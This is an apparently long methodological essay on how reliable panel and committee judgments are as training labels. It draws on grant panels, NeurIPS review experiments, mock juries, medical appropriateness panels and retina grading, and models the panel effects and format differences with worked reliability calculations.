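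Pier and colleagues call such exchanges "score calibration talk". They found 71 instances, which took up about half an hour over the four meetings. In 15 of them, someone challenged another person's score, and panels with more challenges also changed more scores. With only four panels, this is weak evidence that the challenges caused the changes, since a panel that disagreed more initially would probably have more challenges and more changes. The researchers also found that the more the reviewers within panels converged on an application, the further apart the panels tended to move (a correlation of −0.61 from 20 data points). They suggest that each panel works out its own standard for the scores, which helps its members agree with each other but not with other panels.

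The panels differed in more than overall harshness, so subtracting each panel's average would not put their scores on a common scale. One panel was harsher than the rest, averaging 3.8 against about 3.2 for each of the others, where higher scores are worse. Yet it gave an application called "Abel" a 2.0, while one of the milder panels gave it a 5.0. Adjusting for harshness would widen that gap.

### How a panel effect lowers the noise ceiling

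A panel effect, or a shift that one panel's members share on a case, adds a term to the equation for ratings. When member *i* of panel *p* rates case *j*, the rating is

$$X_{jpi} = T_j + P_{jp} + E_{jpi}$$

where $T_j$ is the average that a great many panels would give, $P_{jp}$ is the panel effect and $E_{jpi}$ is the member's remaining individual deviation.

Suppose the cases ($T$) account for 0.4 of the variance in ratings, panel effects ($P$) for 0.2 and individual deviations for 0.4. Two members of the same panel share $T$ and $P$, so their ratings correlate at 0.6. Members of different panels share only $T$, so their ratings correlate at 0.4. The 0.2 difference is the proportion of the variance due to panel effects, which a developer with only one panel can't estimate.

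A developer who has one panel of five, sees the correlation of 0.6 and treats the members as independent would calculate a reliability of 5 × 0.6/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or 0.88, and a noise ceiling of √0.88, or 0.94. But averaging the five ratings reduces only the individual deviations, because all five members share the panel effect. The highest correlation that a predictor of $T$ can expect with the panel's mean is really

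$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4/5}} = \sqrt{0.59} \approx 0.77$$

Enlarging the panel hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of members, the ceiling would be √(0.4/0.6), or 0.82. Adding panels is much more effective, because their separate effects partly cancel out. With *m* panels of *n* members each, the reliability of the overall average is

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{case}} + \sigma^2_{\text{panel}}/m + \sigma^2_{\text{individual}}/(mn)}$$

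With the same variance shares, ten people could provide labels of quite different quality:

| Arrangement | Reliability of the average | Ceiling on the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One panel of ten | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Two panels of five | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Five panels of two | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The table assumes that panel effects are equally large in groups of every size, which may not be true.

The figure of 0.94 is the ceiling for predicting this particular panel's mean ratings, provided that its shared views follow a pattern a model can learn. For example, the panel might consistently rate experiments with animals harshly. A model that learned such views perfectly would correlate at 0.94 with that panel's mean ratings, but at only 0.63 with a second panel's. If the panel effect instead depends on accidents, such as who spoke first, no model can learn it and the ceiling stays at 0.77.

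Panel effects can be larger than in this example. In one experiment, 13 physicians reviewed the hospital records of 95 patients who had suffered serious complications, such as kidney failure. They rated how far medical care had caused the complication and how good the care had been. They then discussed the records in pairs and rated them again. The reliability of their ratings was:

| Rating | Same pair, before | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
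|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the complication | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion made the two members of a pair agree much more with each other, but it barely improved agreement between pairs. If these figures apply to single ratings, then after discussion 17% of the variance in the quality ratings came from differences between patients' records and 41% from differences between pairs. The highest correlation a model could reach with a pair's average rating would then be about 0.46, not the 0.86 estimated from agreement within pairs alone.

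Even before discussing a record, the physicians also agreed more with their partners than with other physicians, apparently because partners who had worked together for a while had learned to judge alike. Recording private ratings before each discussion is therefore not enough to make members of a standing panel independent.

### Whether discussion brings committees closer

Pier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in Finland, where researchers randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels. Both panels evaluated the same 65 medical grant proposals on a six-point scale, with two reviewers per proposal in each panel. The kappa between the two panels' scores was 0.23 after discussion, and also 0.23 when the researchers averaged the two reviewers' scores without discussion. Discussion therefore did not appear to make the scores more reproducible than averaging did, although the confidence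 intervals (0.08 to 0.39 and 0.00 to 0.46) are wide enough that it could have helped or harmed somewhat.

The panels' scores differed by two points or more on 26% of the proposals after discussion, compared with 14% when the researchers used averages. The kappas were equal, so this gap doesn't show that the averages were more reliable. Averages tend to lie near the middle of a scale, where large differences are rare even between panels that score at random.

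NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran much larger experiments in 2014 and 2021, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 2021 repeat, in which the committees didn't know anyone else was reviewing their papers.

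| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa, calculated from the decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In 2021, the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with the 35.1% expected if both had accepted papers at random. The 23.0% slightly understates their disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, and kappa falls to 0.31.

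Between the first reviews and the final scores, authors replied to the reviewers and the reviewers discussed the papers. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose from 0.575 to 0.586, so the replies and discussion hardly changed how well one committee's scores predicted the other's. If a predictor perfectly matched the score that committees would give on average, it would correlate with a single committee's final average scores at about √0.586, or 0.77.

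For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions about acceptance. A developer who saw only one of these unanimous decisions would probably treat it as an especially trustworthy label.

Rare verdicts were the hardest to reproduce. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. One set picked 29 papers for prominent presentation at the conference and the other picked 25, again with only three in common. Those picks also depended on how widely a paper would appeal, which may be especially subjective. The disagreement over ethics flags is more worrying for training a model to recognise unacceptable actions, if such actions are rare in the data.

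Beygelzimer and colleagues showed each committee's chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers with split decisions. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper a borderline case on which the committees had no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair thought their own committee was right, and in only 7%, the other committee. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. Combining the committees' findings would help with such papers, but not with borderline ones, where both committees already know the same facts.

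Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the two committees didn't always have the same information. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that some authors put more effort into replying to the committee that seemed more favourable, and in 50 cases replied only to the one with the higher scores.

Cortes and Lawrence attribute the 2014 inconsistency to individual reviewers' opinions. They fitted a model to about 6,000 scores and adjusted for each reviewer's harshness. About half of the remaining variance was shared by a paper's reviewers, and the other half was specific to individual reviewers. They consider this consistent with the 0.55 correlation between committees.

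But the 0.55 is a correlation between averages. If each committee had three independent reviewers whose scores had a reliability of 0.50, the averages should correlate at 0.75. The standard error of the measured correlation is 0.065, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A simulation by Cortes and Lawrence, which also treats the reviewers as independent, predicts that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first one accepted. The second committee actually accepted about 50% of them. Cortes and Lawrence point out that this difference is within sampling error and that the simulation leaves out the discussions.

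A panel effect would explain both gaps. Most papers had only one committee, so the model could not separate a paper's quality from an opinion its reviewers had come to share. If there was a panel effect, then with three reviewers per committee, about 37% of the variance in the adjusted scores came from the papers, 13% from the committees and 50% from individual reviewers. These estimates are rough, but they show how a panel effect can be mistaken for agreement about the case when nearly every case has only one panel.

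### Juries deciding how much to punish

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, recruited 3,048 ordinary citizens in Phoenix, Arizona, for 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury considered one of 15 personal injury cases in which a company was at fault, and decided on punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. The jurors first recorded their private judgments, then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. Every jury did this twice, once with a rating from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe) and once with a dollar amount.

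Schkade and colleagues conclude that juries are more erratic than individuals, because their dollar awards varied more. The standard deviation was $14.1 million for jury awards and $2.7 million for the median private awards of their members. The published version of the research, *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), likewise concludes that deliberation made awards more erratic.

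Greater spread isn't the same as lower reliability, however, because juries also distinguished more sharply between mild and serious cases. The share of variance that came from the cases was actually higher for juries than for single jurors. The fairer comparison is with six people who never meet, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability that their average should have:

| Judgment | One person | Average of six people, expected | Jury of six |
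|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment rating | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Logarithm of the award | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Award in dollars | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

For punishment ratings, a deliberating jury of six was about as reliable as the average of two people judging independently. The result was similar for the logarithms of the dollar awards. On raw dollar amounts, juries may have done slightly better than an average, perhaps because they can persuade a member who wants to award a billion dollars to accept less, whereas a single award of that size distorts an average. But the 0.01 is rounded, and neither method came close to producing usable labels.

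These figures cover only the 401 juries that reached a verdict on both scales. The other 108 were probably more divided than most, so including them might have made juries look less reliable. Schkade and colleagues received support for the research from Exxon, an oil company with an interest in limiting punitive damages.

Discussion made the ratings more extreme. The average rating fell from 1.84 in private to 1.54 after deliberation in the five mildest cases, and rose from 5.06 to 5.36 in the five most serious. Psychologists call this group polarisation, and Schkade and colleagues describe two explanations for it. Members of a group that leans towards severity hear mostly arguments for severity, and people who want to stand out in the direction the group approves of will shift their ratings once they know the others' views.

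If every jury moves the same way on a case, the shift becomes part of $T$, the average over many panels. A parallel-panel design can detect the shift only by comparing verdicts with the jurors' private ratings, and that comparison doesn't show whether the shift is an improvement. Polarisation can also enlarge chance differences between panels, for example when one jury happens to have several harsh members who encourage each other. About a fifth of the verdicts were at least as high as the highest private judgment of any member of that jury.

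Separate juries agreed much more on punishment ratings than on dollar awards. When Schkade and colleagues repeatedly drew one jury per case and compared the sets, the typical correlation was 0.69 for ratings and 0.24 for dollars. Even among juries that chose the same rating, a 4, labelled "substantial", awards ranged from $200,000 at the 10th percentile to $5 million at the 90th. The jurors had no reference point for how much money a substantial punishment requires, so each jury had to create its own, much as the NIH panels had to decide for themselves what a 4 meant.

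### Expert panels that agree better

The best results come from medicine. In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a panel of experts rates a procedure's benefits against its risks, on a scale from 1 to 9, for many kinds of patients. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) set up three separate nine-member panels for coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart) and three for hysterectomy. They used the ratings to classify each procedure as inappropriate or not, and the heart procedure also as necessary or not.

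| Verdict | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Heart procedure inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

A kappa of 0.83 is far higher than any in the studies of grants and papers. The panels agreed even more often about whether the heart procedure was inappropriate, but the kappa was lower, which implies that they called it inappropriate in only about 5% or 6% of the scenarios. By a rough calculation, if one panel judged the procedure inappropriate for a certain kind of patient, another would have agreed about 55% of the time, compared with around 90% for "necessary".

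The hysterectomy results show that two panels may not be enough to measure reproducibility. Two of the panels agreed with each other on 88% of the scenarios, but the third agreed with them on only 70% and 74%. With only two panels, the researchers could have found the method's reproducibility impressive or rather poor, depending on which two they convened.

Disagreements over scenarios can also be larger or smaller in practice, because some kinds of patient are much more common than others. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of procedures classified as necessary varied by 20%, but the share classified as inappropriate varied by 100%, which presumably means that one panel's criteria would flag twice as many patients as another's. They conclude that such criteria can help compare populations but should not by themselves direct the care of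 individual patients.

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared three deliberately different panels: one made up entirely of ophthalmologists, one from several specialties that met in person, and one from several specialties that worked by mail. Over 2,894 scenarios, their weighted kappa was 0.53, respectable for panels with such different members. But the two mixed panels considered surgery inappropriate in about 7% of the scenarios, and the ophthalmologists in only 0.4%. This difference almost disappeared in a sample of 1,020 real operations, where the ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met in person each classified 92% as appropriate. The study suggests they may have agreed so well because few of these patients had surgery they didn't need.

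Several features could explain why the medical panels reproduced each other's verdicts better than the grant panels did, most obviously the wider range of medical cases. The NIH panels compared applications that were all good enough to win funding, at least after revision, whereas the heart scenarios apparently ranged from patients who clearly needed the procedure to patients who should not have it. But range can't be the whole explanation, because NeurIPS committees judged everything researchers submitted and reached a kappa of only about 0.34.

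The medical question was also narrower. A panel member had to weigh the benefits and risks of one procedure for one kind of patient. Conference reviewers have to decide how much weight to give novelty and rigour, and the NIH's scale gives reviewers only one adjective per score, such as "outstanding" or "exceptional", so they have to decide what it means. But a narrow question did not guarantee a high kappa, as the verdicts on inappropriate procedures show.

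The makeup of the panels may also have mattered. Shekelle and colleagues drew members at random from lists of nominated experts but kept the mix of specialties the same, so no panel had far more surgeons than another. The cataract study suggests this is a sensible precaution. Panel makeup may matter less when people's backgrounds have little to do with their judgments. In the jury experiment, the average punishment ratings of men and women correlated at 0.99 across cases, as did those of the richest and poorest jurors.

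Finally, the medical panels may have had more independent information behind each verdict. If all nine members rated every scenario for themselves, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.33 with no panel effect, the average would have a reliability of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for three raters. In an NIH panel of 12, only three members are assigned to review a given application. The other nine score it after hearing what those three think, so their scores add much less information than nine independent scores would.

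None of these studies changed one feature at a time, so they can't show which features made the difference. Pier and colleagues propose having every panel in a field score the same few standard applications as a benchmark, which researchers could test directly. This might have helped with "Molloy", where the chair and the reviewers disagreed about what a 4 meant. It would probably help less with "Abel", which got its best score from the panel that was harshest overall.

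## Changing the format of the deliberation

Two panels that follow identical rules often disagree, so a disagreement between a panel that met and a panel that worked by mail is no evidence that the medium mattered. Researchers first have to know how far two panels of the same format differ. Let $r_{AA}$ be the correlation between the verdicts of two panels that both use format A, $r_{BB}$ the same for format B, and $r_{AB}$ the correlation between one panel of each kind. The attenuation rule then estimates how closely the underlying verdicts match across the two formats:

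$$\rho = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

If panels correlate at 0.60 within each format and 0.57 across formats, ρ is 0.95, and changing the format barely lowers the correlation. If they correlate at only 0.30 across formats, ρ is 0.50, and people in the two formats are in effect judging different things. The correlation stays the same if one format raises every verdict by the same amount, so the average verdicts must be compared separately.

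### Meeting in person or working by mail

Washington and colleagues ran the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method four times for heart operations and hysterectomies, with three panels that met and one that worked entirely by mail. The three in-person panels appear to be the ones Shekelle and colleagues reported, which supplies the baseline:

| Verdict | Kappa among in-person panels | Kappa, mail against in-person | Ratio |
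|---|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure necessary | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Heart procedure inappropriate | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.37 |

The ratio is a rough estimate of ρ that treats kappa as a correlation and assumes that mail panels are as repeatable as in-person ones. The last two ratios exceed 1, which true values can't, so they reflect how much chance affects comparisons between so few panels. Outright contradictions were rare. The two methods never split between "inappropriate" and "appropriate" or "necessary" on the heart procedure, and they split between "inappropriate" and "appropriate" on only three of 636 hysterectomy scenarios. Washington and colleagues conclude that the mail process reproduced the in-person verdicts about as well as in-person panels reproduce each other's.

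The right baseline depends on whether the mail panel was compared with the in-person panels individually or pooled. Three panels' pooled verdicts are less noisy than one panel's, and by the Spearman–Brown formula a fourth in-person panel should agree with the pool at about 0.88, 0.63 and 0.62. Compared with those figures, the mail panel did slightly worse on the heart procedure and better on hysterectomy, so working by mail still did not consistently lower agreement.

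One mail panel per procedure isn't enough to show whether working by mail changes a panel's judgments, though. One in-person hysterectomy panel differed from the other two, and if it had happened to work by mail, the medium would have looked like the cause.

*Comparison of appropriateness ratings for cataract surgery* (Tobacman, Scott and colleagues, 2001) compared two panels of mixed specialties, one that met and one that worked by mail. The panels agreed on about 68% of 2,894 scenarios, with a weighted kappa of 0.64, and gave opposite verdicts on 1%. These are apparently the two mixed panels from the 1999 cataract study, where adding a third panel of only ophthalmologists lowered the overall weighted kappa to 0.53. If so, changing who sat on the panel reduced agreement more than changing whether the panel met or worked by mail.

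The panel that met called fewer scenarios "uncertain" and more "appropriate". Tobacman and colleagues suspect that talking face to face resolved people's doubts, but the two panels had different members, which could also explain the difference. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996) avoids this problem by following one Dutch panel through two rounds of rating 1,126 reasons for heart surgery. Most verdicts stayed the same, but a significant number moved from equivocal to definite. If meetings generally have this effect, "uncertain" would be needlessly hard to predict for a model trained on a mixture of mail and in-person labels, because the label would depend partly on whether the panel met.

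### Twenty groups rating mental health treatments

An English research programme offers a better test, because it ran two groups for every combination of formats. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) describes the design. In 20 groups, 346 general practitioners and mental health professionals rated how appropriate four treatments were for patients with chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic fatigue. There were 64 scenarios, each rated from 1 to 9. Everyone first rated the scenarios alone. Sixteen groups then met, discussed each scenario and rated it again in private. Members of the other four groups never met. They received by mail their own first ratings and the distribution of their group's ratings, then rated every scenario again.

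The mail groups were much more repeatable, with two pairs reaching kappas of 0.88 and 0.89, against 0.41 and 0.65 for the comparable pairs of groups that met in person. Group size accounts for most of this difference, and possibly all of it in one of the pairs, so the difference is not strong evidence against meetings. The mail groups had about 42 members each and the in-person groups had about 11, and a median of 42 ratings is more stable whatever the medium. By the Spearman–Brown formula, enlarging the in-person groups to 42 independent members would raise 0.41 to about 0.73 and 0.65 to about 0.88.

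The groups that met agreed more closely among themselves, which would have misled anyone who judged the formats by internal consensus. They already agreed more closely in the first round, before anyone had met, so the discussion can't be the only reason.

Carpenter and colleagues also found that, between the two rounds, average ratings moved towards favouring treatment by 0.15 points less in the mail groups than in the others. Among groups of the same format, the average changes had a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, so two such groups would typically differ by about 0.10. The difference due to medium is slightly larger than this ordinary difference between groups, and both are tiny on a nine-point scale. Profession mattered far more. Before any discussion, general practitioners rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did.

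These figures describe a group's average over all scenarios. Two groups can have the same average and still disagree about particular patients, which is why the kappas are low.

### Grant panels on the telephone

Research funders have moved many panels to telephone or video, mostly to save money. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier evidence that scores usually change little after discussion, and even less in teleconferences, where discussions are also shorter. In some studies, discussion moved only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

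That percentage limits how much the medium could matter. If meeting by telephone cancelled the influence of discussion altogether, a panel's decisions would differ from those it would have made in person on about 10–13% of proposals. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees with the same format disagreed on 23% of papers. The comparison is rough because conferences and funders differ, but it suggests that replacing the people on a panel changes more decisions than moving the same people to the telephone.

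There is little direct evidence on the effect of changing the format. One comparison found no significant difference between teleconference and face-to-face panels in average scores, the spread of scores or how contentious the proposals were. But two panels could rank the same proposals in opposite orders and still have equal averages. A funder would have to send the same proposals to several panels of each kind to find out whether the medium changes which ones get funded.

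Reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute. Most of the 671 reviewers Gallo and colleagues surveyed thought discussion had affected the outcome, although some commented that it changes very few minds. Nearly a third did not think the chair of their latest panel had managed the discussion effectively. Two panels that used the same medium may therefore have been run quite differently, and a dataset that records only "teleconference" would not show this difference.

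### What anonymity adds

People who work by mail usually don't know who else is on the panel, and they can't argue, interrupt or see who holds which opinion, so mail and meetings differ in several ways at once. The English groups, even those that met, gave their final ratings in private, which may be one reason why the medium shifted the average so little.

The NIH reviewers who followed one another to a 5 on the "Molloy" application announced their scores aloud. Private scoring might have prevented this, or the reviewers might have been persuaded to give a 5 anyway. To isolate the effect of anonymity, researchers could run the same written discussion with many groups, half under real names and half under pseudonyms, and compare how closely the groups in each condition agree with one another.

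### What people read and what they see first

Among the in-person English groups, half of those assuming realistic resources and half of those assuming ideal ones received a systematic review of the research on the treatments. Without the review, ratings moved 0.16 points less towards treatment between rounds, about the same as the effect of working by mail. The review also made groups more likely to agree with the published evidence, but across all the groups that met, verdicts matched the evidence in only 51% of 192 comparisons.

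The researchers also varied the instructions, asking some groups to assume the health service's actual resources and others to assume ideal ones. Women rated the treatments more favourably under ideal resources, but men did not. If that difference is real, adding a constant would not convert ratings from one format into the other, because the size of the adjustment would depend on who was in the group. But the difference, which had a p-value of 0.031, may well be due to chance. Carpenter and colleagues tested 18 such combinations of personal characteristics and format, and about one of them should pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

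The order of cases is also part of the format, though few datasets record it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics moral dilemmas in different orders, along with a public health choice worded in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Both order and wording affected the answers, and philosophers were no less susceptible than the others. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

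A slow judgment might involve days of research, which is much more than a short delay. The dilemmas also left nothing to look up, whereas someone checking a political claim can find a document that overrides a first impression. But developers often want considered judgments on moral questions because there is nothing to look up. For those questions, the result is a reason not to assume that telling people to reflect will keep the order of the questions from affecting their answers.

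Presenting cases in a fixed order can make judgments look more reliable than they are. Suppose 80% of people approve of an action when they judge it first and 60% when they judge it after a more disturbing case. If every session uses the first order, repeated sessions will keep producing about 80% and won't reveal the order effect. Randomising the order gives about 70% overall and turns the effect into noise that averages out over more judgments. It also lets a developer measure the effect, if the records show which order each person saw.

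### Voting or arguing to a consensus

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared voting with discussion until everyone accepts one answer as ways to settle disagreements among three graders. The images were photographs of the retina from people screened for diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists first graded each image alone on a five-step scale from no disease to proliferative disease, the most severe grade. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they reached full consensus, a process Krause and colleagues call adjudication. Since the specialists and images were the same under both rules, only the rule and the discussion it required could change the label.

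The two sets of labels look nearly interchangeable at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. They differ on 113 of 1,813 images, or about 6%:

| Adjudicated grade | Images | Majority gave the same grade | Majority gave a milder grade | Majority gave a more severe grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
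| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |

Most of the agreement between the majority vote and the specialists' final grades comes from healthy eyes. The majority vote had labelled as mild only half of the images that the specialists finally called mild, and it had missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 they finally called moderate or worse. Adjudication raised the grade 97 times and lowered it 16 times, whereas random wavering would have produced something closer to an even split.

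The consensus was probably more accurate in some cases, and in others the three specialists had probably just talked each other into a stricter standard. A specialist can point out a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, that two colleagues overlooked, or show that a dark spot is dust on the lens because it appears in the same place in other photographs. Another panel should be able to confirm these corrections. But the specialists also found that the official definitions were ambiguous in places, for instance between moderate and severe disease, and many disagreements disappeared once they had worked out their own more precise definitions. A second panel could define those boundaries differently. The specialists said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than clinicians normally do.

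Two sets of labels in the study could both be described as "adjudicated by three specialists", but they were made using different conventions for judging whether a patient might have macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Graders looked for fatty deposits near the centre. The adjudicators counted deposits within two disc diameters of it in the images used to tune the model, but only within one in the images used to test it.

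Adjudication can't catch every mistake either. The specialists discussed only images they had disagreed on, so if all three overlooked the same lesion, the wrong grade went uncorrected.

The choice of rule also affected how well the models scored. Krause and colleagues used the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, an older model scored 0.952 against the majority labels and 0.942 against the adjudicated ones, while the final model scored 0.986 against both. For mild or worse disease, higher image resolution improved the AUC by only about 1% against the majority labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated ones. Higher resolution presumably helped the model find small lesions that the majority had missed, so some of these correct detections counted as errors against the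 majority labels. A team that tested only against the majority labels might have concluded that higher resolution wasn't worthwhile.

With only one panel of specialists, researchers cannot tell how much of the consensus another panel would reproduce. Krause and colleagues recommend comparing separate adjudication groups for this reason. Schaekermann and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, later used five panels of three specialists and three procedures: adjudication in person, remote adjudication in which graders took turns reviewing disputed images, and the same remote process with a rubric that required them to grade specific features. They conclude that the rubric can speed up consensus without compromising label quality. A rubric can also record conventions that a panel would otherwise invent in conversation.

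### Discussing a case or just looking again

Discussion could improve a verdict through persuasion, or just by giving people more time or a second look at the case. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, separated these explanations in an experiment with paid online workers. One task was to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic. The other, which had official guidelines, was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

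In the main version, 316 workers first labelled texts alone. The researchers then put workers who disagreed into groups of three, each with one dissenter, and had them argue in a text chat under pseudonyms. After two rounds, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". Another 26 workers saw how others had answered but couldn't talk to them, and 24 only looked at the cases again.

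On the 25 sentences with known answers, workers who had discussions became significantly more accurate. The two groups without discussion showed no detectable improvement, though they were so small that a modest one could easily have been missed. The accuracy scores left out anyone who answered "irresolvable", which may somewhat overstate the benefit of discussion if it led people to give up on the hardest sentences.

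How people exchange arguments also seems to affect accuracy. In other research on the same kind of task, showing workers each other's written justifications raised their average accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, while having them argue back and forth live raised it by 16.7.

Discussion did not resolve every disagreement. Schaekermann and colleagues counted a disagreement as resolved only if every group member ended with the same one of the two labels. Groups were less likely to resolve a case when their members blamed the disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Workers blamed vague definitions more often for the sarcasm task (43%) than for the task with guidelines (28%). Groups were also less likely to resolve a case when everyone contributed about equally, and the resolutions they did reach were less often correct. The difficulty of the case is a simpler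 explanation for this than a benefit from letting one person dominate. Everyone has something to say about a hard case, but if someone missed something obvious, one person can point it out and the others need only agree.

Schaekermann and colleagues also argue that their format discouraged groupthink, because only about half of the groups that began two against one ended in agreement with the majority. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved. If 50% of groups had adopted the majority's label, 40% had remained split and 10% had adopted the dissenter's, the result would have been the same, even though groups adopted the majority's label five times as often as the dissenter's. The result does show that a two-to-one vote and a discussion often lead to different labels.

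The "irresolvable" option makes these splits visible. If the rules had required a unanimous answer, some groups would have given one despite their disagreement, and a developer would have received a label that looked as reliable as the rest.

### When an AI system leads the discussion

AI systems can now do part of a facilitator's job. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained one to read people's opinions on a political question, draft a statement the group might accept, and revise it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

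A group's preference for a statement does not show that the result is repeatable, because a second group could be equally pleased with a statement that recommends something else. Using the same AI system for every group can also bias parallel panels in the same way. Human mediators differ from group to group, so their leanings add noise between panels and partly cancel out. If the AI system tends to steer people towards compromise, all the panels will shift in the same direction. They will then agree with one another more than human-led panels do, and the labels will look more reliable even if the extra agreement comes entirely from the mediator. Researchers would have to repeat the deliberations with a different system, or with none, to detect the shift.

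### Pooling labels from different formats

Whether a developer can safely mix labels from different formats depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose that, among the verdicts of whole panels, 60% of the variance comes from the cases, 15% from the way a particular format affects particular cases, and 25% from panel effects and other noise. Two panels of one format then correlate at 0.75 and two panels of different formats at 0.60, so ρ is 0.80. A developer who can afford two panels per case could have both meet in person, or have one meet and one work by mail. The share of the variance in the target that their average captures is:

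| Target | Two in-person panels | One in person, one by mail |
|---|---|---|
| What in-person panels conclude on average | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| What panels conclude on average over many formats | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Mixing formats makes it harder for a developer to predict in-person verdicts, because the mail panel's verdicts include effects of the mail format. But if the developer wants a verdict that doesn't depend on the format, mixing helps, because the peculiarities of the two formats partly cancel out. If format had no effect on verdicts, mixing formats and using only one would work equally well for either target.

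A developer who wants labels from one format should therefore pool them with labels from another only if at least two panels of each format have judged the same sample of cases and ρ is close to 1. The average verdicts should also match, or differ by a constant that the developer can subtract. For yes/no labels, the developer should check the rarer verdict separately, since the retina labels had a weighted kappa of 0.91 even though the majority vote missed nearly 12% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. On the evidence so far, mail and in-person panels with the same mix of specialties come closest to meeting these conditions. Majority votes and adjudicated verdicts don't meet them for mild eye disease.

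The format must also not depend on the kind of case. If one hospital adjudicates its images and another takes a vote, the first will appear to have more cases of mild disease, and a model that can recognise each hospital's camera will learn to use the camera to predict the diagnosis. Limited budgets encourage mixing formats, because it makes sense to discuss only the disputed cases. The resulting labels are probably better than votes alone, but the format then varies with the difficulty of the case, and nobody can later separate the effects of the two by comparing the labels.

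All of these checks require recording the format with every label: the medium, the time allowed, the reading material, the order of cases, who could see whose votes, how the final verdict was decided, and any definitions the panel adopted. The individual votes from before the discussion are also worth keeping, because a developer can work out the majority verdict from them but can't recover them from a consensus.

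## Slow judgments as data for training and testing models

By 2018, researchers had datasets of slow judgments, including court verdicts and reviewers' scores for academic papers. But these datasets didn't record how long each judgment took or what the person first thought. Evans and colleagues therefore collected their own data. They hoped to train models to predict a person's slow judgments partly from fast ones, which are much cheaper to collect.

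### What the 2018 dataset could measure

Volunteers answered two kinds of question by giving a probability. In Fermi comparisons, they judged which of two quantities was larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and could not look anything up. In the other task, they judged whether a claim by a US politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. In both tasks they gave a fast answer and then had two more periods to change it.

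| | Fermi comparisons | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the fast answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Further time to revise it | 60, then 180 seconds | 90, then 360 seconds |
| Participants | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments, fast and slow | 18,577 | 7,974 |
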